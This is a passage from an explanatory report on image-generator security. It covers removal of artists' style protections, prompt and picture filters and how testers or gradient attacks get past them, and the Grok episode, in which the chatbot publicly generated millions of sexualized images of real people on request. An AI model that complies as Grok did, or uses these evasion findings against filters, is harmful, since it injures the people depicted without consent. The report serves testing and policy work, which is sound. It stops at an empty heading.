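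In February 2026, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues published *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, which used general image-editing models against six protection schemes, including Mist and several watermarks. In one test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh. CLIP ranked his style in its top three for 1.3 percent of the resulting pictures. This rose to 74.6 percent when the FLUX model cleaned the paintings before fine-tuning, compared with 48.2 percent for an earlier method built for the purpose. However, CLIP ranked his style first for only 4.1 percent, and it is hard to tell how much of the style had returned without a score for unprotected paintings.

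Pleimling and colleagues also concluded that LightShed failed to remove Mist's protection properly, although one of them had helped to develop LightShed. In their small study, 15 people compared generated pictures of cats. They judged pictures made from Mist-protected photographs treated with LightShed worse than those made from unprotected photographs in over 85 percent of pairs. However, their judgments didn't differ significantly between pictures made from unprotected photographs and those made from untreated Mist-protected ones. Since Mist did no measurable harm in this test, the test can't show how well LightShed removes it. LightShed may itself have damaged the photographs. The study didn't cover Glaze or Nightshade.

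### The developers' replies

The Glaze team has responded to critics by disputing their measurements and by updating the tool. The first dispute was about IMPRESS, a removal method from 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran its code and reported several limitations. They objected that its evaluation relied on automatic scores and that it had little effect for artists who weren't already famous enough to be in the model's training data. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections. They used human judges, and their best method did as well with contemporary artists (43.5 percent) as with historical ones (42.2 percent).

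In a note on that study, the Glaze team wrote that the effect of the attack varies considerably between styles and artists, and Hönig and colleagues also found large differences between artists. The Glaze team had first tested its own version of the attack and acknowledged that the original code produced better pictures. According to the Glaze website, the team used what it learned to make version 2.1 more resistant. Hönig and colleagues had used version 1.1.1 for their main study and found version 2.0 similarly ineffective. They accept that version 2.1 protects against the specific attacks they described.

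Before LightShed appeared, Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would still serve artists if developers detected the altered pictures, because leaving those pictures out of training is what opt-out lists were supposed to ensure. This holds only if developers discard the pictures. LightShed can also remove the alterations, which lets developers train on the pictures after all.

### The disadvantage of protecting first

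Version 2.1 of the protection tool can't protect a picture that an artist already published with version 1. The artist can replace the file on a website, but imitators may already have the old copy, and web archives may keep it. An imitator can then wait for a better tool for removing the alterations, switch to another model or try several fine-tuning programs until one works.

When artists alter their images against model training, the imitator gets the advantage that the maker of adversarial examples usually has. Someone who attacks a finished classifier can study it and fit the change to its weaknesses, but an artist has to fit the change to models and training methods that may not exist yet. The artist also needs every picture to be protected against every method, while the imitator needs only one method that works on one artist. Hönig and colleagues trace this argument to earlier research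 that found the same problem with photographs altered against facial recognition.

Someone designing a protection can try to anticipate how it will be removed. Pleimling and colleagues did this for UnGANable, a tool that protects photographs of faces from manipulation. They ran their cleaning model at every step of the search for the protective pattern, so that the pattern would survive it. They tested this on 17 photographs whose protection they had previously removed, and the new protection survived cleaning on only about three. This is weak evidence about other tools, but the designer in this test knew exactly which cleaning model the attacker would use, which a real artist would not know.

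### What an artist and a company can conclude

An artist can reasonably use the latest version of Glaze to hinder casual imitators if the visible changes are acceptable, but would be unwise to rely on it to publish a picture that would otherwise have stayed offline. Artists can't use the tools to check how well a particular style is protected, and results differ so much between artists that an average success rate is a poor guide. Especially valuable works are better protected if the artist doesn't post them at full size, or doesn't post them at all. Artists can use Nightshade to put collective pressure on developers, but it doesn't protect their own style or pictures. One person's contribution matters most for a subject with few pictures.

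A company that trains on web images should count them by concept, especially in small updates, where a few hundred altered files can outnumber the clean ones for a rare subject. It shouldn't assume that a large data set protects it. A good overall FID could hide damage to one concept. Before releasing an update, the company can generate ten pictures for each of 2,000 common concepts, only 20,000 in all, and compare them with the previous version's pictures from the same seeds. Because the damage spreads to related words, poison aimed at "dog" may show up under "puppy" even if "dog" is not on the list. The company should also keep the previous version so that it can return to it.

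LightShed's results suggest that a company could find many of the altered images before training a model. Leaving them out avoids both their poisoning effect and a dispute with an owner who has clearly objected. Cleaning them would preserve some training data, but the company would then depend on a removal method that artists' future tools may be designed to defeat.

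## Testing safeguards against harmful images

Without safeguards, a user may be able to get a harmful image just by typing a request, with no backdoor or poisoned data. The developer or operator can filter the training data, remove concepts from the model's weights, check the prompt and check the finished image. Each safeguard misses different things, so an assessor should find out which ones a product has before choosing tests.

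### Filtered training data and removed concepts

Before training, the developer filters the collected images by running classifiers over them, comparing them with hashes of known illegal images, and removing whatever these methods flag. In a collection of billions, even a low miss rate leaves many harmful images in place. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) recounts that researchers found hateful images and child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion. Cleaned versions of the dataset appeared later, but developers had already trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an earlier version.

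Even a perfect filter on the training data would not prevent every harmful image, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. For example, a model trained on ordinary photographs of a politician and of strangers in handcuffs can generate a fake image of the politician being arrested.

Concept removal is meant to make a trained model unable or unlikely to draw something it has already learned. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a different group from the one behind the survey of diffusion models, compared nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three of them leave the weights alone and steer each denoising step. The simplest, the negative prompt, puts a description of the unwanted content in place of the empty prompt that Stable Diffusion normally compares with the user's:

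$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_{neg})+g\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_{neg})\big)$$

Here $e_p$ and $e_{neg}$ are the embeddings of the prompt and of the unwanted content, and $g > 1$ sets the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets points away from the unwanted content, so amplifying it pushes the picture further in that direction. But if the user asks for exactly that content, the two predictions are nearly equal and the correction almost disappears.

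Other methods change the weights. UCE, which was also used to repair backdoors, computes new key and value matrices much as the EvilEdit attack does, but it makes a forbidden phrase act like a harmless one. A third group of methods fine-tunes the model.

Copyrighted cartoon characters were especially hard to remove, because each character is a separate concept and can appear in many forms. Without a defense, 83 percent of the prompts for them produced the character. UCE lowered this to 55 percent, but SPEED, another editing method, did not help (85 percent). Two fine-tuning methods, MACE and TRCE, lowered it further, to 28 percent and 16 percent. MACE also reduced the CLIP score, a check of general performance, from 31.0 to 23.9, while TRCE reduced it only to 30.4. TRCE and the benchmark share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

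### Checks on the prompt and on the finished picture

Wei and colleagues report that prompt filters and safety checkers are widely used. Neither requires changing the model's weights. Like other classifiers, both do worse on inputs unlike their training data and raise false alarms, and an attacker can search for inputs that they mislabel.

Zhang and colleagues added several filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured how many of their harmful prompts still produced a harmful picture. The table shows three of their 14 categories and the average of all 14.

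| Filter | What it checks | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflicts | Cartoon characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 97.6% | 84.6% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 2.1% | 22.2% | 3.0% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 1.3% | 11.0% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| NSFW-I | Picture | 17.2% | 81.6% | 82.3% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | Picture | 83.4% | 36.5% | 79.0% | 51.0% |
| All four | Both | 0.0% | 18.1% | 3.0% | 8.9% |

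The paper gives an average of 17.0 percent for NSFW-T, but its 14 category figures average 24.7 percent. The keyword list did best partly because the researchers wrote it for the risks in this benchmark, after finding that existing lists covered too few of them. It may not include the words a real user would choose. The comparison also leaves out harmless prompts, so a filter that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0 percent.

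Each of the two image filters works mainly on the content it was designed for. NSFW-I stops most pornography but almost no other harmful images, while Q16 stops most other harmful images but almost no pornography. An operator who tested NSFW-I only on nudity would greatly overestimate how much harmful content it stops.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested picture classifiers separately from any generator. They labeled about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some made by AI, as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, and ran eight classifiers on them. They scored each classifier by its F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of unsafe pictures flagged):

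$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. The best one overall, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 0.85 on sexual pictures but only 0.42 on hateful ones, where Q16 scored 0.53. GPT-4V missed 14 percent of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 43 percent of the safe ones, while Q16 missed 31 percent and wrongly flagged 17 percent. These false alarm rates would probably be lower on everyday pictures, because the researchers used search terms for unsafe content to collect even the safe pictures in the test.

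Several classifiers did worse on AI-made pictures than on pictures from the web. Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.83 on sexual pictures from the web and 0.73 on AI-made ones. Artistic styles and pictures arranged in a grid caused many of the errors. A classifier trained only on AI-made pictures did better on those than on pictures from the web, so an operator should ask what kind of pictures a filter was trained on.

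Qu and colleagues also used the iterated gradient attack on the classifiers, changing each color value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five conventional classifiers had labeled all of the pictures correctly before the attack, but labeled at most 0.3 percent correctly after it. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Two classifiers based on models that process both pictures and text still labeled 47 to 71 percent correctly. A customer of an image service can't easily use this attack, because the generator sends the picture directly to the classifier. The result matters more for image editors and other products that accept uploads.

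### Building a test

A test begins with a list of harms. The 14 categories in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* come from the usage policies of seven companies and platforms, and range from explicit sexual pictures to company logos and political metaphors. An assessor should start from the operator's rules, because services may differ on whether they allow content such as political satire. Each category may need several kinds of request. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), which covers commercial generators, reports refusals separately for requests that name a protected character, logo or celebrity and for requests that only describe one. A combined rate would not show whether a safeguard recognizes only names.

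The choice of prompts strongly affects the result. *Unsafe Diffusion*, a 2023 study, was an early attempt to collect them. Its 434 harmful prompts, mostly published by users on the website Lexica, covered pornography, violence, disturbing scenes and hate. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a user deliberately seeking unsafe content had a 16 to 51 percent chance of getting it from a model. When Zhang and colleagues ran several collections through the same procedure, 46 percent of the pictures from *Unsafe Diffusion*'s prompts were harmful, compared with 32 percent for another early collection and 74 percent for their own. Theirs scores high by design, because they tried every prompt on two models and discarded any prompt that failed to produce the intended content.

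The assessor should start with plain requests, in words an ordinary user might choose, and then bring in testers who adapt their requests to the system's refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that such testers can still get past current safeguards, even when an operator combines several filters.

The tester also has to repeat each prompt. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* uses two pictures per prompt and counts the prompt as a failure of the safeguards if at least one is harmful. By this measure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 fails on 79 percent of prompts. The share of its pictures that are harmful is lower, unless the two pictures for each prompt are always both harmful or both harmless. If the two pictures are independent draws, that share is between 54 and 79 percent.

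The judge, whether a model or a person, needs clear instructions. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gives a small model a description of the harmful elements to look for in each picture, and the model was 92 percent accurate. Giakoumoglou and colleagues used eight people, who rated each picture as safe, mild, moderate or extreme in five categories. The raters agreed closely on sexual and violent pictures (about 0.85 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on hate and stereotypes (about 0.6). The results also depend on the cutoff for harm. When mild cases were counted as harmful, 47.6 percent of the pictures from sexual prompts and 43.6 percent of those from stereotype prompts were harmful. Counting mild cases as safe would lower these figures to 38.4 and 32.0 percent.

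Raters who look only for the requested harm can miss other harms. Of the images generated from prompts about self-harm, 34.5 percent showed self-harm but 71.9 percent showed violence, so the raters had to score every image in all five categories.

The last part of the test measures how often the system wrongly refuses harmless requests. It should include ordinary requests in their usual proportions and borderline cases, such as a breastfeeding guide, a Renaissance nude, a poster for a Holocaust museum or a Halloween costume with fake blood. The assessor should report the two groups separately, because refusals will be much more common in the second. The set of ordinary requests has to be large, because measuring a refusal rate of 1 percent to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 requests.

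### Results for current models

Zhang and colleagues tested eight downloadable models and found that 77 to 92 percent of their prompts produced a harmful picture, depending on the model. They conclude that more capable models are riskier because they follow complicated requests better. However, Stable Diffusion 3, which had the highest rate, was one of the two models used to select the prompts. HiDream was not used for selection and still reached 90 percent, so selection probably explains only some of the pattern.

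PixArt, another of the eight, produced harmful pictures for 21 percent of the explicit sexual prompts and 93 percent of those about weapons and conflicts. The researchers infer that its developers changed the model to suppress pornography and neglected other harms. The pictures alone can't show whether the developers changed the weights or filtered the training data.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues published a test of five downloadable models in October 2026. They switched off all external filters and had people rate 1,500 pictures, 250 for each of five types of harmful prompt and 250 for harmless news captions. Prompts for gore succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the other harmful types between 34 and 48 percent. FLUX.1-dev produced sexual content for 66 percent of the sexual prompts. The two models that hobbyists had fine-tuned and advertised as able to produce such content did so for 54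 and 50 percent. Each model's percentage is based on only 50 pictures, so the gap between FLUX.1-dev and these two could partly be chance.

Harmless prompts can also lead to harmful pictures. Of the 250 pictures made from news captions, the raters found sexual content in two, stereotypes in eight and violence in one. These numbers are too small for a reliable rate, and some news captions may describe violent events. Checking the prompt can't prevent this kind of failure, because nothing is wrong with the prompt, so only checking the picture or changing the model can help.

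Some pictures are harmful without showing anything shocking. A cheerful cartoon poster can give children dangerous advice about medicine, and a forged record can support a fraud. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for such pictures and sent them to 11 commercial generators, including GPT Image 2, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and several versions of Google's Nano Banana. On average, the generators refused 2.45 percent of them, with rates ranging from 0.45 percent for Wan 2.7 Image to 5.4 percent for GPT Image 2.

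Three AI models scored how fully each picture fulfilled the harmful request, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. People also rated 300 of the pictures, and their rankings agreed closely with the automatic ones. Zhu and colleagues report that the generators that followed the prompts best also produced the most harmful pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.96. This correlation is partly built into the measurement, because every prompt was a request for something harmful, so a picture that followed its prompt closely was bound to score high on harm.

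The benchmark doesn't measure how common such requests are in real use. Its refusal rates also cover only harmful prompts, so they can't show whether GPT Image 2 refuses more of them because it is better at detecting harm or because it refuses more prompts in general.

Zhu and colleagues then ran safety classifiers on 500 of the harmful pictures and on 200 harmless ones of the same kinds, such as diagrams, records and screens.

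| Classifier | What it checks | Harmful pictures flagged | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Prompt and picture | 43.0% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general policy | Picture | 62.6% | 0% |
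| GPT-5.4 with separate questions | Picture | 90.8% | 0% |

ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful pictures only slightly more often than harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 found almost three times as many harmful pictures when given both the prompt and the picture as with the picture alone, so an operator who checks prompts and pictures separately may lose useful information.

In the last row, GPT-5.4 answers separate questions about each of five ways a picture can support harm, such as faking evidence or imitating an authority. The researchers designed these questions around the same five functions as their benchmark, so the method may find fewer pictures that support harm in other ways. The zeros in the last column mean there were no false alarms among 200 pictures, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent.

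### Ten million requests a day

A low rate of wrong refusals can still affect many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 0.1 percent of them are harmful. If its checks catch 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 1 percent of the harmless ones, the service will refuse 9,500 harmful requests and 99,900 harmless ones each day.

There are then 10,000 harmful requests a day. The service refuses 9,500 of them and produces harmful pictures for the other 500. It also refuses 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless requests, so only about 9 percent of its 109,400 refusals are correct.

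A second check reduces the number of harmful pictures but also wrongly refuses more harmless requests. If it catches 80 percent of the remaining harmful cases, independently of the first check, 100 harmful pictures a day still get through. If it also refuses 1 percent of the harmless requests that passed the first check, wrong refusals rise to a total of about 199,000. The second check would probably catch fewer harmful cases than this, because two classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same ones.

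The operator can set a different threshold for each category of harmful image. A fake nude of a real person does far more damage than a bloody horror scene, so it may be reasonable to accept more wrong refusals to prevent fake nudes than to prevent gore. An assessor should therefore ask for the rates of missed harmful images and wrong refusals in each category. A safeguard that catches 95 percent of harmful images overall could still catch only 50 percent of those in a rare but serious category.

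The example also leaves out repeated attempts by the same person. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a person who makes ten attempts has about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. A website's operator can count refusals per account and slow down or suspend people who keep trying.

### Hosted and downloadable models

An operator who keeps the model on its own servers controls all four layers. It can keep records, block accounts and add a new category to the prompt check on the day a problem appears. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave out the checks on the prompt and the picture. They can also leave out methods that steer the denoising, such as the negative prompt, because these are part of the program around the model. Only the filtering of training data and changes to the weights still have an effect.

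These last two layers are harder to undo, but fine-tuning can restore what a developer removed. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found weaknesses in concept removal as protection for downloadable models. Users don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, because sharing websites offer finished versions and small LoRA add-ons. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested hobbyist versions including Juggernaut-XL, which is fine-tuned from SDXL. Juggernaut-XL produced sexual content for 50 percent of the sexual prompts, compared with 32 percent for SDXL.

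A downloadable model therefore needs to be tested both with the checks switched on, to show what an ordinary user of the standard program will get, and with them switched off, to show what anyone with the files can make. A developer who publishes only the first result gives a misleading picture of the risk. For a hosted service, only the first test is relevant, unless the operator uses a public model that its users could run elsewhere.

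The greeting-card company is in between. It downloads a public model but runs it on its own servers, so its customers can't remove the checks. The company still has to make sure the checks are there, because its engineers may have loaded the weights without the accompanying filters. Checking the picture is more useful for this product than checking the prompt, because the company writes all the prompts itself and is mainly concerned about a harmless prompt producing an offensive picture.

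### Material that testers may not generate

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to generate the images it should block. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, trying to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails. Deleting the images at once or having a program judge them doesn't make the test legal. Even a test of the prompt check alone needs legal advice beforehand, because a request that gets past the check could count as an attempt.

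In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal exception through a change to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test models for this ability. Anyone who wants to rely on such a scheme should first confirm that it is in force and covers them by name or category. An authorization in one country gives no protection in another, which matters if the servers or some of the testers are abroad.

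Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at universities and at the child-protection organization Thorn, developed a test that produces no pictures. It is meant for websites that host LoRA add-ons, some of which offenders have trained specifically to make abuse material. The test loads an add-on into its base model, feeds in random noise without any prompt, and records the activity of the network's inner layers during denoising. It then averages the results:

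$$\Phi(\Delta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the add-on, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ random noise inputs, and $H^{(t)}$ is the list of activity values at step $t$ of $T$. The program never turns the result into a picture. A simple classifier, trained on add-ons of known type, uses the averages to classify a new add-on as harmful or not.

Classifying the add-on's weights directly is simpler than the noise method but can rely on superficial differences. Among SDXL add-ons from the website Civitai, those for adult content tended to have larger weights because their makers had trained them differently. When the researchers rescaled the weights to remove this difference, the direct method's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while the noise method's stayed above 0.92.

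For the main experiment, authorized organizations gave the researchers access to add-ons made for child abuse material, but not to the underlying pictures. The noise method identified all 18 add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. It wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of harmless add-ons for the first two models and 4.2 percent for FLUX, where the researchers could use only 4 noise inputs instead of 512. With so few examples, the true detection rates could be below 100 percent. Finding 18 out of 18, for instance, is compatible with a true rate as low as 85 percent.

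A website that receives 100,000 harmless add-ons a month would have to review up to 1,000 false alarms at a 1 percent rate, and about 4,200 at the rate for FLUX. That may be acceptable for a harm this serious if the reviewers have the legal authority to examine the flagged files.

The method tests only whether someone trained an add-on directly on abuse material. It doesn't detect harmful abilities that come from combining several add-ons or merging models, and it doesn't show whether a base model can produce such material by combining what it learned from lawful pictures. The operator of a general image service still needs other evidence of that, such as records of how the developer screened the training data, or a test by someone legally allowed to run it.

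## Recorded misuse and the duties the law puts on providers

A safeguard test shows what a generator produces on request, but not how often users make such requests. Most public evidence on actual use concerns sexualized pictures of real people. The largest recorded case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok can generate and edit pictures, and it has a public account on X, Musk's social network.

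### The Grok case

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. LexisNexis reports that a few plain words were enough to make Grok show someone undressed or in a bikini.

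Demand rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days up to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. At the peak, users had Grok undress people thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes threads under women's own photographs in which the requests became increasingly degrading.

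On January 8 or 9 (reports differ), X limited the feature to paying users, and on January 14 it announced that nobody could use Grok's account on X to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still drew women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private, so an assessor who tested only the account on X would have missed these pictures.

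People kept making such requests after the change. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 33,000 posts containing them in February and over 15,000 in March. In late March, its researchers could still open sexualized pictures that Grok had posted in December.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and several countries blocked Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator ran parallel inquiries. The European Commission opened an investigation into X. Bloomberg reported in mid-January that the tool was still running in the United States with limited government intervention.

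### What the estimates count

The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of $n=20{,}000$ pictures that Grok had posted between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an analysis assisted by AI classed $k=12{,}995$ of them as sexualized. The Center then scaled this share up to all $N\approx4.6$ million pictures from the period:

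$$\hat N=N\cdot\frac{k}{n}\approx 3.0\text{ million}$$

Random sampling adds little uncertainty to this figure. The usual 95 percent margin of error, $1.96\,N\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ with $p=k/n$, is about 31,000 pictures. The estimate for children, about 23,000, is less precise because the Center extrapolated it from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the classification also relies on judging age from appearance.

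The definition of "sexualized" matters more to the estimate than the sampling does. The Center counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. This includes Musk's joke picture of himself. According to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center didn't assess whether the people shown had consented. The estimate also doesn't measure the number of victims, since one photograph could be used to make a series of altered versions.

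The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports on the same events using a smaller sample of users' requests, which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected.

| Who measured | Material | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 random pictures, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized pictures of anyone, including in swimwear | 65%, or 3.0 million |
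| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 pictures, January 1 to 7 | Sexualized pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Trinity College researcher | About 500 posts | Requests for nonconsensual pictures of real women or minors with clothing removed or added | Nearly three-quarters |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Keyword search, November 2025 to April 1, 2026 | Requests to change a woman's clothing or appearance | Over 428,000 posts |

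The first two results are closer than they look. The Center counted almost two million pictures of women in eleven days, and Conger and colleagues counted at least 1.8 million in nine. The agreement is useful because readers might otherwise doubt the Center, which campaigns against online hate and which Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But both groups used AI models to classify the pictures, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. Both totals also leave out pictures users made in private.

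The keyword search found far fewer requests than the other groups found pictures, probably because no list of keywords covers every way to ask. The search is more useful for tracking the trend than for estimating the total. Outside researchers also depend on X for access to data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company blocked his organization's research on such images and that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

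### Nudify sites and apps

A "nudify" tool turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites that let users upload a picture of a real person and receive a sexualized picture or video. Some were built for this purpose, and others were general editing or face-swapping tools without adequate safeguards. Users typically get a few free pictures and then pay, sometimes as little as $1 per picture.

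The sites had an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December and March. This figure is a modeled estimate from the web traffic company SimilarWeb, and it leaves out 21 sites without data. If it is the sum of each site's visitors, a person who visited three sites counts as three visitors. It also doesn't show how many visitors made a picture. But the researchers searched only the open web and believe there are more tools than they found.

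The Institute for Strategic Dialogue believes the market has grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers. The market may well have grown, but the two studies' totals are weak evidence of this because the newer study covered over five times as many sites.

Download figures for phone apps are harder to interpret. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Users had downloaded them more than 705 million times, but many may have wanted to swap faces or edit photos for harmless reasons. Both stores removed most of the apps, and by June the Institute's searches for the usual terms no longer found any.

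Large companies could make nudify apps harder to find with small changes. About a quarter of the 161 million visits to the ten most popular nudify sites over three months came from ordinary search results. Less than 4 percent came from social media, where YouTube was the largest source. Six chatbots, including Grok, refused to list nudify apps when asked, while Google, Bing and Yahoo showed links to them on the first page of results.

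### Child abuse material, fraud and political deception

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it taken down. The IWF's *Child Sexual Abuse Website Types* covers 310,437 web addresses. This total doesn't measure how much of the material comes from image generators, because it includes material made without AI and a single report can concern one picture or thousands. The charity separately counted 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, but that count excludes still pictures. Part of the rise may come from analysts looking harder and getting better at recognizing AI material.

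There is less evidence about fraud. Tests by Zhu and colleagues show that fraudsters could get forged records from commercial generators, but not how often they do. The best-known loss, about $25 million at the engineering firm Arup in 2024, involved a fake video conference, so it isn't evidence about text-to-image models.

The political cases overlap with sexual abuse. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) cites a study by the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation that linked 50 of the European Parliament's 720 members to deepfake pornography. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said that opponents had passed off AI pictures of her in lingerie as real, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). These cases show that politicians are targets, but not whether any voter changed their mind.

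Some widely repeated percentages are no better founded. Attack of the Fanboy reports that about 98 percent of AI pornography is made without consent. Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026) attributes to the United Nations the claim that up to 95 percent of all deepfakes are nonconsensual pornography. The two percentages have different denominators, and neither article explains how its figure was calculated.

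### How much of this needed a technical attack

Almost none of the recorded sexual misuse needed the kind of attack that researchers study on classifiers. Grok's users typed plain requests. Nudify sites advertise the service, and their customers upload a photograph and pay. People who run a downloaded model themselves can leave out the safety checks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites research that found nearly 35,000 public add-ons and other customized models for reproducing real people's likenesses, all made by using fine-tuning for its normal purpose.

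According to The Guardian, users on X coached one another on how to word their requests. Of the recorded misuse, this came closest to an attack, because it is a simple way to look for gaps in a safeguard.

Grok was following its users' instructions when it generated the pictures that harmed people, whereas a classifier that misreads a stop sign is making an error. Making Grok more resistant to altered characters, hidden triggers or membership tests would not have prevented these pictures.

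However, the share of misuse that involves an attack is unknown, because these counts come from public posts and openly advertised sites. They don't include anyone who gets past the safeguards of a closed service and keeps the picture private.

### The European ban

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that make two kinds of material, under prohibitions added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The first kind is realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, generated or altered without the person's explicit consent. The second is child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

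The ban applies to a provider, the company that puts a system on the market or into service, if the system is intended to make such material, as a nudify site is. It also applies to the provider of a general-purpose generator if the prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which a user can get without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent that result and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports.

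The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, checks on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and ways for people to report abuse. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore needs test results as well as a list of filters, and has to repeat the tests as the state of the art improves. The text doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so a provider whose service handles ten million requests a day and lets 100 harmful pictures through can't tell from the wording alone whether it complies.

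The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification", so for downloadable models it is unclear whether the phrase covers deleting a filter from the program or loading a small add-on made by someone else. The introduction says only that corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, taking account of how the provider released it, for example as open source.

The ban on use covers only deployers who intend to make prohibited material with a system, so it doesn't cover a nude generated by accident. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore falls under national criminal law instead, as did most of Grok's users, although the provider may still have broken the rules.

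Many of the pictures counted in the Grok case would also fall outside the ban. It covers pictures of exposed genitals, buttocks, female breasts and other intimate parts, and of sexually explicit activity. It explicitly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so an ordinary picture of a woman in a bikini isn't covered, even if she finds it humiliating. Nobody has published how many of the three million pictures the ban would cover. An assessor checking compliance should count the prohibited material separately from the wider category that an operator may want to block anyway.

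The regulation allows doctors to generate intimate pictures of identifiable patients who can't consent, but only for diagnosis and treatment. The clinic that makes skin illustrations for students would need the patient's explicit consent, or would have to use pictures in which nobody can be identified.

The ban on systems that make child abuse material doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defense. The regulation's introduction mentions red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) as an example, but a tester still needs to find that defense in the law of the country concerned.

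The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until January 8, 2027. Until the Commission adopts a final version, providers should record how they interpreted the unclear terms and which tests support their conclusions.

### Fines and doubts about enforcement

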